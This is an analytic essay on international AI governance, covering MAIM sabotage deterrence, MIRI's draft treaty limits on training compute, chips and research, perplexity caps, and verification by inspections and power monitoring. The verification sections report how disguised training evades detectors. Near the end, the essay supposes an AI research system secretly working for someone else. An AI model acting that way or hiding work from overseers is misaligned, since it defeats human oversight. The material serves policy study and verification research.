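A state that could sabotage a rival's project might still hold back for fear of retaliation. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney infer that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They describe how the United States could exploit that fear by promising massive retaliation for any maiming attack, hardening its data centres and hiding its projects' progress. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good communication.

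Hendrycks and Khoja believe the American threat deters attacks on infrastructure. If it works as well as they think, it presumably protects American data centres too, which would make China's threat to sabotage them less credible.

A government would also have to believe it was in mortal danger. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the world treats AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. To reverse this, leaders would have to be very confident that superintelligence was coming and would decide who ruled. China's leaders might reasonably doubt this, since China is not far behind and could probably steal what it cannot build. Its nuclear weapons might also survive anything an early superintelligence could do, especially if China kept their control systems off any network.

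Hendrycks and Khoja expect national security officials to work out the stakes, since their job already includes spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. Norms can also change, and mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) supports part of this, arguing that foreign governments may come to fear that the United States would use advanced AI to end their countries' existence ("trampling"), even if nobody knows whether such an advantage is technically possible. Mazarr's reading of Chinese opinion in early 2026 was calmer. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and did not expect a moment of strategic defeat.

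### Why delay may not deter

If sabotage works but not reliably, whether the threat of it deters the other side depends on how much that side wants what it would gain by succeeding. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

A government values a strategic monopoly at 100, its AI programme at 10 and the status quo at zero. If it makes a bid for monopoly, rivals will try to sabotage the project. If they fail, the government gains 100. If they succeed, it loses the programme and nothing else. With even odds, the bid is worth

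0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45,

so the government goes ahead. The sabotage would have to succeed about 91% of the time before the bid was no longer worth making.

A nuclear first strike involves the same kind of sum with very different numbers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, contains a formula for the smallest prize that would justify one:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

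Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt, whatever the outcome. If D were 1,000 and π were 1%, then, ignoring I, the prize would have to exceed 99,000. Nuclear deterrence is so strong because a failed first strike is catastrophic for the attacker. In the bid for superintelligence, D is only the lost programme, which is expensive but not catastrophic, and any prize above 10 is enough.

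Rehman and colleagues also pointed out that a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, which is about what it would have lost to the sabotage. In the example, halting is then worth −10. A bid with only a 1% chance of surviving is worth slightly more, at −8.9, so a threat against the project alone would deter the government only if the sabotage was certain to work. MAIM's defenders can fairly object that a state would lose less than that by halting, since it could give up only the recursion and keep its chips and commercial models. But even if it lost nothing by halting, the sabotage would still have to succeed 91% of the time to deter it.

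The bid looks better if sabotage only delays it. If the government can rebuild after each attack, and each of its attempts has an even chance of success, it will lose one programme on average before it succeeds. The bid is then worth 90, as long as no rival succeeds first. If the rivals are sabotaging each other equally, as in the tabletop exercises, the delays may not change who is ahead.

A state that cannot make its sabotage more reliable can threaten other damage. At even odds, the added penalty would have to exceed 45, or four and a half times the value of the whole AI programme. There is hardly that much to destroy within AI, so the state has to threaten ports, power grids or armies. Abecassis considers this shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment dangerous, because credible threats of denial tend to be more stable and less likely to escalate. *Strategic Preemption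 Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* rests on the assumption that a state controlling AGI would dominate its rivals in every field, leaving them unable to strike back. If rivals can punish only a state whose bid has failed, the penalty needed in the example rises from 45 to 90. They therefore have good reason to punish early, while the project is unfinished and the evidence is weakest.

The threat of sabotage is most useful against leaders who already partly believe they should stop, because sabotage can then succeed much less often and still deter them. Suppose a government sees a 40% chance of losing control of what it builds, and thinks that would be as bad as a monopoly would be good. The prize is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and sabotage needs to succeed only two times in three to deter it. At a 50% chance of losing control, the government would have no reason to proceed even if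 nobody threatened it.

Real governments do not decide by expected value alone. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might give up a bid with a favorable expected value because they would hate to lose a huge investment or start a war. But he says they could also gamble out of fear or ambition, or let private companies carry on because interfering might ruin the country's chance of winning. He thinks neither the United States nor China is content with second place.

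Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is worth having even if it does not stop a determined state. That state would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. MAIM needs to work for only some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement. Even a short delay can be valuable, because a recursion running at a tenfold speedup would produce five years' worth of ordinary progress in six months.

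These are good reasons for a state to want the ability to sabotage a rival, but weaker reasons to expect deterrence, which succeeds when the rival does not try to build superintelligence. A state that keeps rebuilding while others keep attacking is still moving towards superintelligence, though more slowly, and the attacks are part of a conflict that MAIM was supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would continue at all costs against such a response. Given the numbers above, that belief depends mostly on the upper rungs of the escalation ladder.

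### False alarms and war

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain by striking first, so a leader who received an ambiguous warning could wait, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal response. Hendrycks and Khoja think it unhelpful to judge MAIM by the assumptions of nuclear deterrence. They compare it with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, though China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons. They made this comparison in September 2025, and events since have weakened it. By the following March, the United States and Iran were at war and Iran was attacking American companies' data centres.

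Arnold describes how a false alarm could start a war. If a government believes that missing a rival's breakthrough would mean permanent subordination, it will act on thin evidence. If it thinks a missed breakthrough would be twenty times worse than a needless attack, then by its own reasoning it should attack once it is about 5% sure, and about nineteen in twenty attacks made at that level of suspicion would hit a harmless project. Its rival can make the same calculation and expect an attack even if it has done nothing wrong, which gives it a reason to strike first. Rehman and colleagues foresaw each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

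Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but they blame the race, which would be dangerous even if no one had proposed MAIM. Other authors give them some support. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Talks, agreed escalation ladders and inspections should reduce the danger, as Hendrycks and Khoja say. But under MAIM, states must also prepare sabotage and leave their data centres exposed to it, and both increase the advantage of moving first.

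Two of the RAND critics have since proposed nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Each would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure so that attacking it was not worthwhile, and the United States would keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. They see hardened data centres, which MAIM treats as a provocation, as stabilising.

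Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, none of which decides the contest. The automation of research at Anthropic has been uneven, as he would expect, but also fast. If AI systems that improve AI did open a large gap between rivals, a hardened data centre would protect the project that everyone else feared, even if its owner could not control the resulting AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that once AI projects can resist covert sabotage, deterrence rests on the threat of missiles alone and becomes unstable.

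Delaney estimates the probability of each step. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will set American AI back by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that all three happen, and about 17% that China attacks effectively but the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

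## What would a verified treaty forbid?

MIRI's draft treaty would set numerical limits instead of relying, as MAIM does, on a nervous rival's judgment. Under the general ban in Article I, no member country may develop or deploy ASI, try to, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. The draft defines ASI as an AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

That definition would not work as a limit on its own, because nobody could safely build a system to test against it. Members therefore also promise to avoid anything that materially advances progress towards ASI, and later articles turn this into limits on training, chips and research. Under Article II, members assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI, so nobody has to prove a motive. Under MAIM, the motive may be the only difference between a large commercial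 project and a bid for monopoly.

### Limits on training

For most activities, the draft leaves the small scale alone, supervises a middle range and forbids everything larger.

| Activity | Free | Allowed under supervision | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP |
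| Keeping AI chips together | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | More than 16, in a declared facility | More than 16 anywhere else |
| Making AI chips | None | In monitored factories | In any other factory |
| AI research | Work on specific applications | "Controlled" research | "Banned" research |

The ceiling for new models is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and leading companies passed it long ago. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short May 2026 guide to the draft, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Countries have accepted limits below their current level before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI draft is milder in one respect, because companies could keep running the models they already had.

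Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than the computation used to make it, but developers can work out only the computation in advance. To close a loophole, their counting rule says developers must count every operation in full even when they use 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process faster but less precisely than the standard 16-bit ones.

To train a model in the middle range, a developer submits all its code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and lets officials examine the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods on an approved list, so nobody can test a newly discovered method at a useful scale. A more lenient earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave an international agency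 30 days to respond and treated silence as approval unless the agency asked for more time. The later draft lets the United States and China veto each other's medium-sized models, which should reassure both, but either could also use the veto to hold up a harmless product.

Existing models need a separate limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running a published model, but they may be able to stop anyone from making it much better through large amounts of further training. The limit of 10²³ FLOP covers both fine-tuning on new data and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a reward for doing them well. The limit applies to each run. Articles II and IV do not settle whether several runs on the same model add up, and a real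 treaty would have to. Twenty runs just below 10²² FLOP would need no permission but would total almost twice the limit.

The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical staff, may exempt training for narrow uses, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. These uses include safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considers safe. The United States or China can veto any exemption. The earlier version instead required a two-thirds vote in a council of 15 countries, where neither country could have blocked an exemption alone.

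MIRI kept its November 2025 limits in 2026. Its guide repeats them all, and the abstract of Scher and colleagues' July conference version still calls the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today". But an unchanged cap gets looser as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models below it to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and because it left some room for better ones. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, as they assume, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve what took about 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 took. To forbid the same models as before, the cap would have to fall to about 2.3 × 10²³. They foresaw this problem, and their proposal lets the director lower the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless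 the United States and China both approve it.

### Why the line falls at 16 chips

People could break a cap on training by using chips that nobody monitors, so Article V requires members to bring every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Chips count as one group if they are in one place, are linked by fast connections, or work on the same task over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold if they were in one building, but two would not. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

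The number 16 comes from combining the training limits with the speed of a chip. An H100's 990 trillion operations per second are 16-bit ones, and it can do about twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a skilled developer would get half the rated speed. Sixteen of them then manage

16 × 1,980 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that speed, the largest cluster that needs no supervision would take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the most a training run can use without permission. Training a forbidden model takes at least 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cluster would have to run secretly for about two years. Scher and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical", which seems about right.

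The same calculation is less reassuring for existing models. Sixteen H100s, which cost half a million dollars in 2025, would reach the limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training in 73 days. A group using them would start from a published model that may have taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The earlier version acknowledges in a footnote that 16 chips is twice the limit the book had described as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues accept that officials might have to cut the number to eight, but that would only double the time to 146 days.

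Almost no private person owns 16 H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The limit could be lower, but a much lower one would affect hobbyists and be harder to enforce, since small clusters are difficult to find.

Article VI would let factories make new AI chips only if officials can follow each one from production to its installation in a declared facility. Factories where this isn't possible would have to stop. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve each transfer of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave, with factories that could supply it for much longer than the few years a chip is useful. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. Even ordinary advanced chips, such as those in phones,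 would need permission to leave the coalition.

Members could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year to keep breakout time long. Breakout time is the time between the start of a violation, open or secret, and the creation of the forbidden system. Destroying all AI chips and closing the factories would lengthen it most, perhaps to a decade or more, because a violator would first have to rebuild the industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the use of the AI it already has, but they admit they may not have struck the best balance.

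### Why the draft restricts research

Limits on training and chips would not last if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues take the threefold yearly saving from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. If a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP now, then after t years it takes

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ FLOP,

which falls to 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, after about 4.2 years. At that point, anyone with 16 H100s could train a model in a week, without asking permission, that the treaty was meant to forbid.

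Governments could respond by lowering the limits. To keep the same protection, they would have to lower the limit on unsupervised clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would fall to the capacity of an ordinary home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

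Progress may also come suddenly. The transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, and another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4. A breakthrough might give governments hardly any warning that the treaty was failing, whereas steady progress would give them time to notice. Research could also produce a kind of AI that needs few specialised chips, and then the limits on chips would no longer help much.

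Article VIII therefore restricts research that would bring ASI closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, and methods for training across many small clusters, which would let people combine clusters that are each too small to need supervision. They also cover the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Chips that do the same work with less electricity would make a data centre easier to hide. Officials would class each restricted topic as either banned or controlled, and scientists could pursue controlled topics under supervision. For banned topics, members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the work.

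Research on specific applications would stay legal, and the draft encourages it. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate models and robots for particular tasks.

### Objections to restricting research

Restricting what people may study is a bigger step than limiting how much computation they may use. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they defend it as necessary because AI would keep improving through better methods if governments limited only computation. This argument is convincing if the goal is to prevent ASI for decades. It is weaker for a pause of a year or two, because better methods would do less to undermine a cap on computation in that time, unless there was a breakthrough.

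It is also unclear whether a democracy could do this lawfully. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private person comes up with it. In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the law violates freedom of speech.

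Scher and colleagues also cite American export rules that held back private work on encryption. Encryption is the more worrying comparison because, like AI methods and unlike a bomb, it consists of ideas and code that a capable person can reproduce without rare materials. The encryption controls lasted only until 1996. Scher and colleagues say precedents show that governments can adopt such a measure, not that it will work. They add that relevant knowledge about AI is already spread across the private sector. They still think pushing such research outside accepted norms would make a difference, because most researchers want to obey the law and have a job.

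Officials would also have trouble deciding which research is banned. The limits on training are numerical, but Article VIII forbids work that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation they require. A method that lets a drug-discovery model learn from less data might help a chatbot just as much. The list in Article VIII covers training methods, while the commentary says the ban must also cover better ways of running a finished model. Members would have an office to answer researchers' questions and update the categories, which rivals under MAIM would lack, but that office would have wide discretion over a whole field of science.

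Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of researchers and the centralisation of chips. They argue that the present course is worse, because it may leave a handful of people in control of ASI. That comparison favours the treaty only if ASI is likely to arrive soon without it. They also suggest keeping the powers narrow, sharing control internationally and being open about how officials use them.

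### Other designs for a treaty

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a cap before MIRI did, in their 2023 paper *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. The treaty's main provision was a ban on developing AI with more than an agreed amount of computation. Countries would also have prepared emergency plans, protected whistleblowers and negotiated the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. MIRI's draft has the same central ban but far more detailed rules on chips and research.

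*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a threshold that would trigger an audit instead of a ban. Developers above the threshold would have to let auditors examine their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This resembles the middle range in MIRI's draft, but without a ceiling above it. The world could keep benefiting from better AI as long as the auditors were satisfied.

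Whether that is safe depends on whether auditors can recognise a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues think they cannot. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align a very advanced AI. If an audit finds the danger only after training, the model already exists and someone might steal or misuse it. Defenders of audits can answer that inspectors could check a model at several points during training. MIRI's draft relies on this below 10²⁴ FLOP, where officials may ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if they see something worrying.

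In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He also proposes strict legal liability for the developers of the riskiest systems. He wants to prevent AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and to encourage AI that serves as a tool. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year, they would make up the thousandfold difference between the caps in about 6.3 years. MIRI's cap would then permit in 2031 roughly what Aguirre's permitted in 2025, unless someone restricted research or lowered the cap.

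Aguirre would also cap how fast anyone may run an AI at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the rated speed of 100,000 H100s. The cap would restrict how many copies of a powerful AI could work together at once, but it would not stop the AI from working. MIRI's draft has no comparable limit on running existing models.

### What should a limit measure?

All these treaties measure computation, although the concern behind them is capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track how well a model predicts text, a measure that lies between the two. Pachocki's reason was that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to make these predictions.

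The first and usually largest stage of training a language model is called pretraining. The model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). To test it, researchers show it text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

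A perfect predictor would score zero. A score of 0.69 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half. Researchers also call the score the pretraining loss.

More efficient training methods would not weaken a limit on loss, as they do a limit on FLOP. If a new method produces an equally good predictor with a third of the FLOP, the loss stays the same. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point, and prefers perplexity to computation because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

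Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear as log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone might be a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. After meeting the milestone, they would move on to the next limit. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits of this kind, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

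Such limits might have to work quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the scores that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old pace but would take about seven weeks at the new one, leaving little time to develop a new way of monitoring AI or to negotiate the next limit.

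Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete scheme would have to make up for them.

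Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not measure its effects. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss was about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. One of Anthropic's concerns, according to Lorica, is that a limit on loss would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

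Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would escape the limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does. Companies under a cap would probably put more effort into other methods than they did when they could freely improve pretraining, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

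Developers could also game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that do occur. An auditor would spot that trick but might not be able to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick or a real improvement, and Pachocki did not say who would judge.

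Even if companies are honest, their scores might not be comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −700 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, the first model scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.54, which makes the second seem far more advanced. Developers could fix this by dividing by the number of characters rather than tokens. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of test texts.

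Larsen and colleagues worry more about research. Under a cap on perplexity, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them in large runs. A thief could take those methods, or a company could break the agreement and catch up very fast. Lorica reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit progress in pretraining methods as well, which is a step toward MIRI's research ban. They support a perplexity cap even on its own because it would gain some time, but they rank it below other ways of slowing AI.

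A treaty could cap both FLOP and perplexity. MIRI's cap on FLOP counts reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses, and adding a cap on perplexity would catch more efficient pretraining. More efficient reinforcement learning would still escape both caps, so members would also need capability tests or restrictions on research. Inspectors can estimate the most FLOP a site could have performed from the number of chips and how long they ran, but to check perplexity they have to test the model itself, which a rival government may be much less willing to allow.

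## Who would check and enforce the treaty?

The draft treaty would give two bodies the judgments that MAIM leaves to a rival. The Executive Council would set policy and approve short-notice inspections. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, update the numerical limits and maintain the list of approved training methods. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

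In an emergency, the technical body's Director-General could make thirty-day changes to the training limits, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research without the Council's approval. The Director-General would not be very independent, because the Council would make the appointment, could end it early and would pay the budget.

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China this much power because no AI treaty could work without them, and because a small council can change the rules quickly. Other countries might negotiate a seat. Until they did, they could recommend amendments, but only the two Council members could adopt them, and adopted amendments would bind every country in the treaty. That is a lot to ask of governments that would also have to open their data centres to foreign inspectors. The draft models the Council on the board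 of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but that board has 35 member countries.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States even though Taiwan does not belong to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

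### Finding the chips

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about. Each member country would look for its own chips, using compulsory reporting, sales records and, if necessary, the police. Other members would look for any it had missed or hidden. Big sites are much easier to find than small ones, partly because they use so much electricity. One H100 chip uses about as much as an American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, and satellites can see the transmission lines. A site with 100 of them uses no more than an apartment block.

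| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models | How hard the site is to find | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still | Year 2 |

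The target dates come from an appendix in which Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest clusters to take two years. But Article V gives members only 120 days to move all of them into declared facilities, which looks unrealistic.

The sites that are hardest to find are also the slowest. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would need almost four months to reach the limit, and somebody might reveal it in that time. But a government could hide many such clusters and link them. Training across distant sites is currently less efficient, and the draft restricts research that would improve it. As a precaution, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will soon be able to train this way with little loss of efficiency.

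Chips for a secret project may already be hidden. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the lower figure is right and a tenth of those chips stayed hidden, a secret project would have 10,000. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also worried that the United States and China would both anticipate inspections and set some chips aside.

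### Checking what the chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors have to tell permitted work, such as running a chatbot, from forbidden training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to do this. The owner declares every job the chips have done, and inspectors re-run parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust to check the declarations. They then add up the chip time the declared jobs used, and the site passes if too little time is left over for a forbidden training run.

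With a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, a site's owner could leave almost no chip time unaccounted for. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a training run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so its owner would have to account for about 96% of them to rule out such a run. To rule out a run spread over a whole year, the owner would have to account for 99.7%.

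A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a chatbot only has to receive and send text. If inspectors kept these connections slow, each group could still run chatbots, but the groups could not efficiently train one model together. Scher and Thiergart think this method is especially promising because inspectors would need access to the building but not to anyone's code. Their example uses groups of 128 chips, which is too many under the draft's limit, since 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about three months.

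*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical sources until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could use the human sources almost immediately, but the value of these sources depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

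Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also fairly hopeful, but they considered violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft treaty's limit, so a method that reliably caught violations on that scale could still miss many smaller ones.

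### Listening to the power supply

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings alone would expose a government trying to hide its AI training, but experiments in 2026 were more encouraging.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip, a successor to the H100. From five seconds of readings, they could tell training from inference and from non-AI work 97% of the time. They then disguised the training in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector that had seen only the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth mixed small updates to the model with a lot of ordinary inference, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power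 during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

The probe has an advantage over the sensors already inside the chips, because the owner controls the software that reports the sensors' readings and could fake them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, achieved an average accuracy of 98.2% with those sensors across twenty kinds of disguise, though only 42.6% on the hardest case.

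Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on a whole data centre's supply could detect training instead. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96% of undisguised runs. The best disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computation to produce an equally good model.

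These results come from simulations, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Their simulated training run also accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power. A run that used 1% of a very large data centre would presumably be harder to detect, and at a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is enough to reach the limit in twelve days. They chose a false alarm rate of one in a thousand for each day of monitoring, so a thousand data centres would produce about one false alarm a day.

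For now, verification requires people on site. Article VII provides for permanent inspectors, cameras and sensors at declared sites. If the technical body still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. The IAEA already does similar monitoring at nuclear sites, using over 1,400 cameras.

Under the draft, foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres, and rely more on automated checks. Governments would understandably insist on this, but the automated checks are the least mature part of the system, and a military data centre is an obvious place for a secret project. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could let a government prove compliance without exposing its secrets, and sensitive sites are where such tools would be most needed.

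Verifying the restrictions on research is even harder, since research may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Article IX relies on interviews, on tracking where former AI researchers work, and on placing auditors inside some companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. In his talk, Scher called this part of the plan a question mark and warned that it would get much harder once AIs did most of the research. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, and nobody can use an interview to find out whether it is secretly working for someone else.

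### From a tip-off to sanctions

Suppose a technician reports that a company has 2,000 unregistered H100s in a warehouse in a member country that has no seat on the Council. The draft cancels any confidentiality agreement the technician has signed, forbids retaliation, and obliges members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The technical body could also learn of the warehouse from a member's spies or satellites.

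Another member government then raises the matter with the country concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, which Scher and colleagues thought too long for AI. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining government can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

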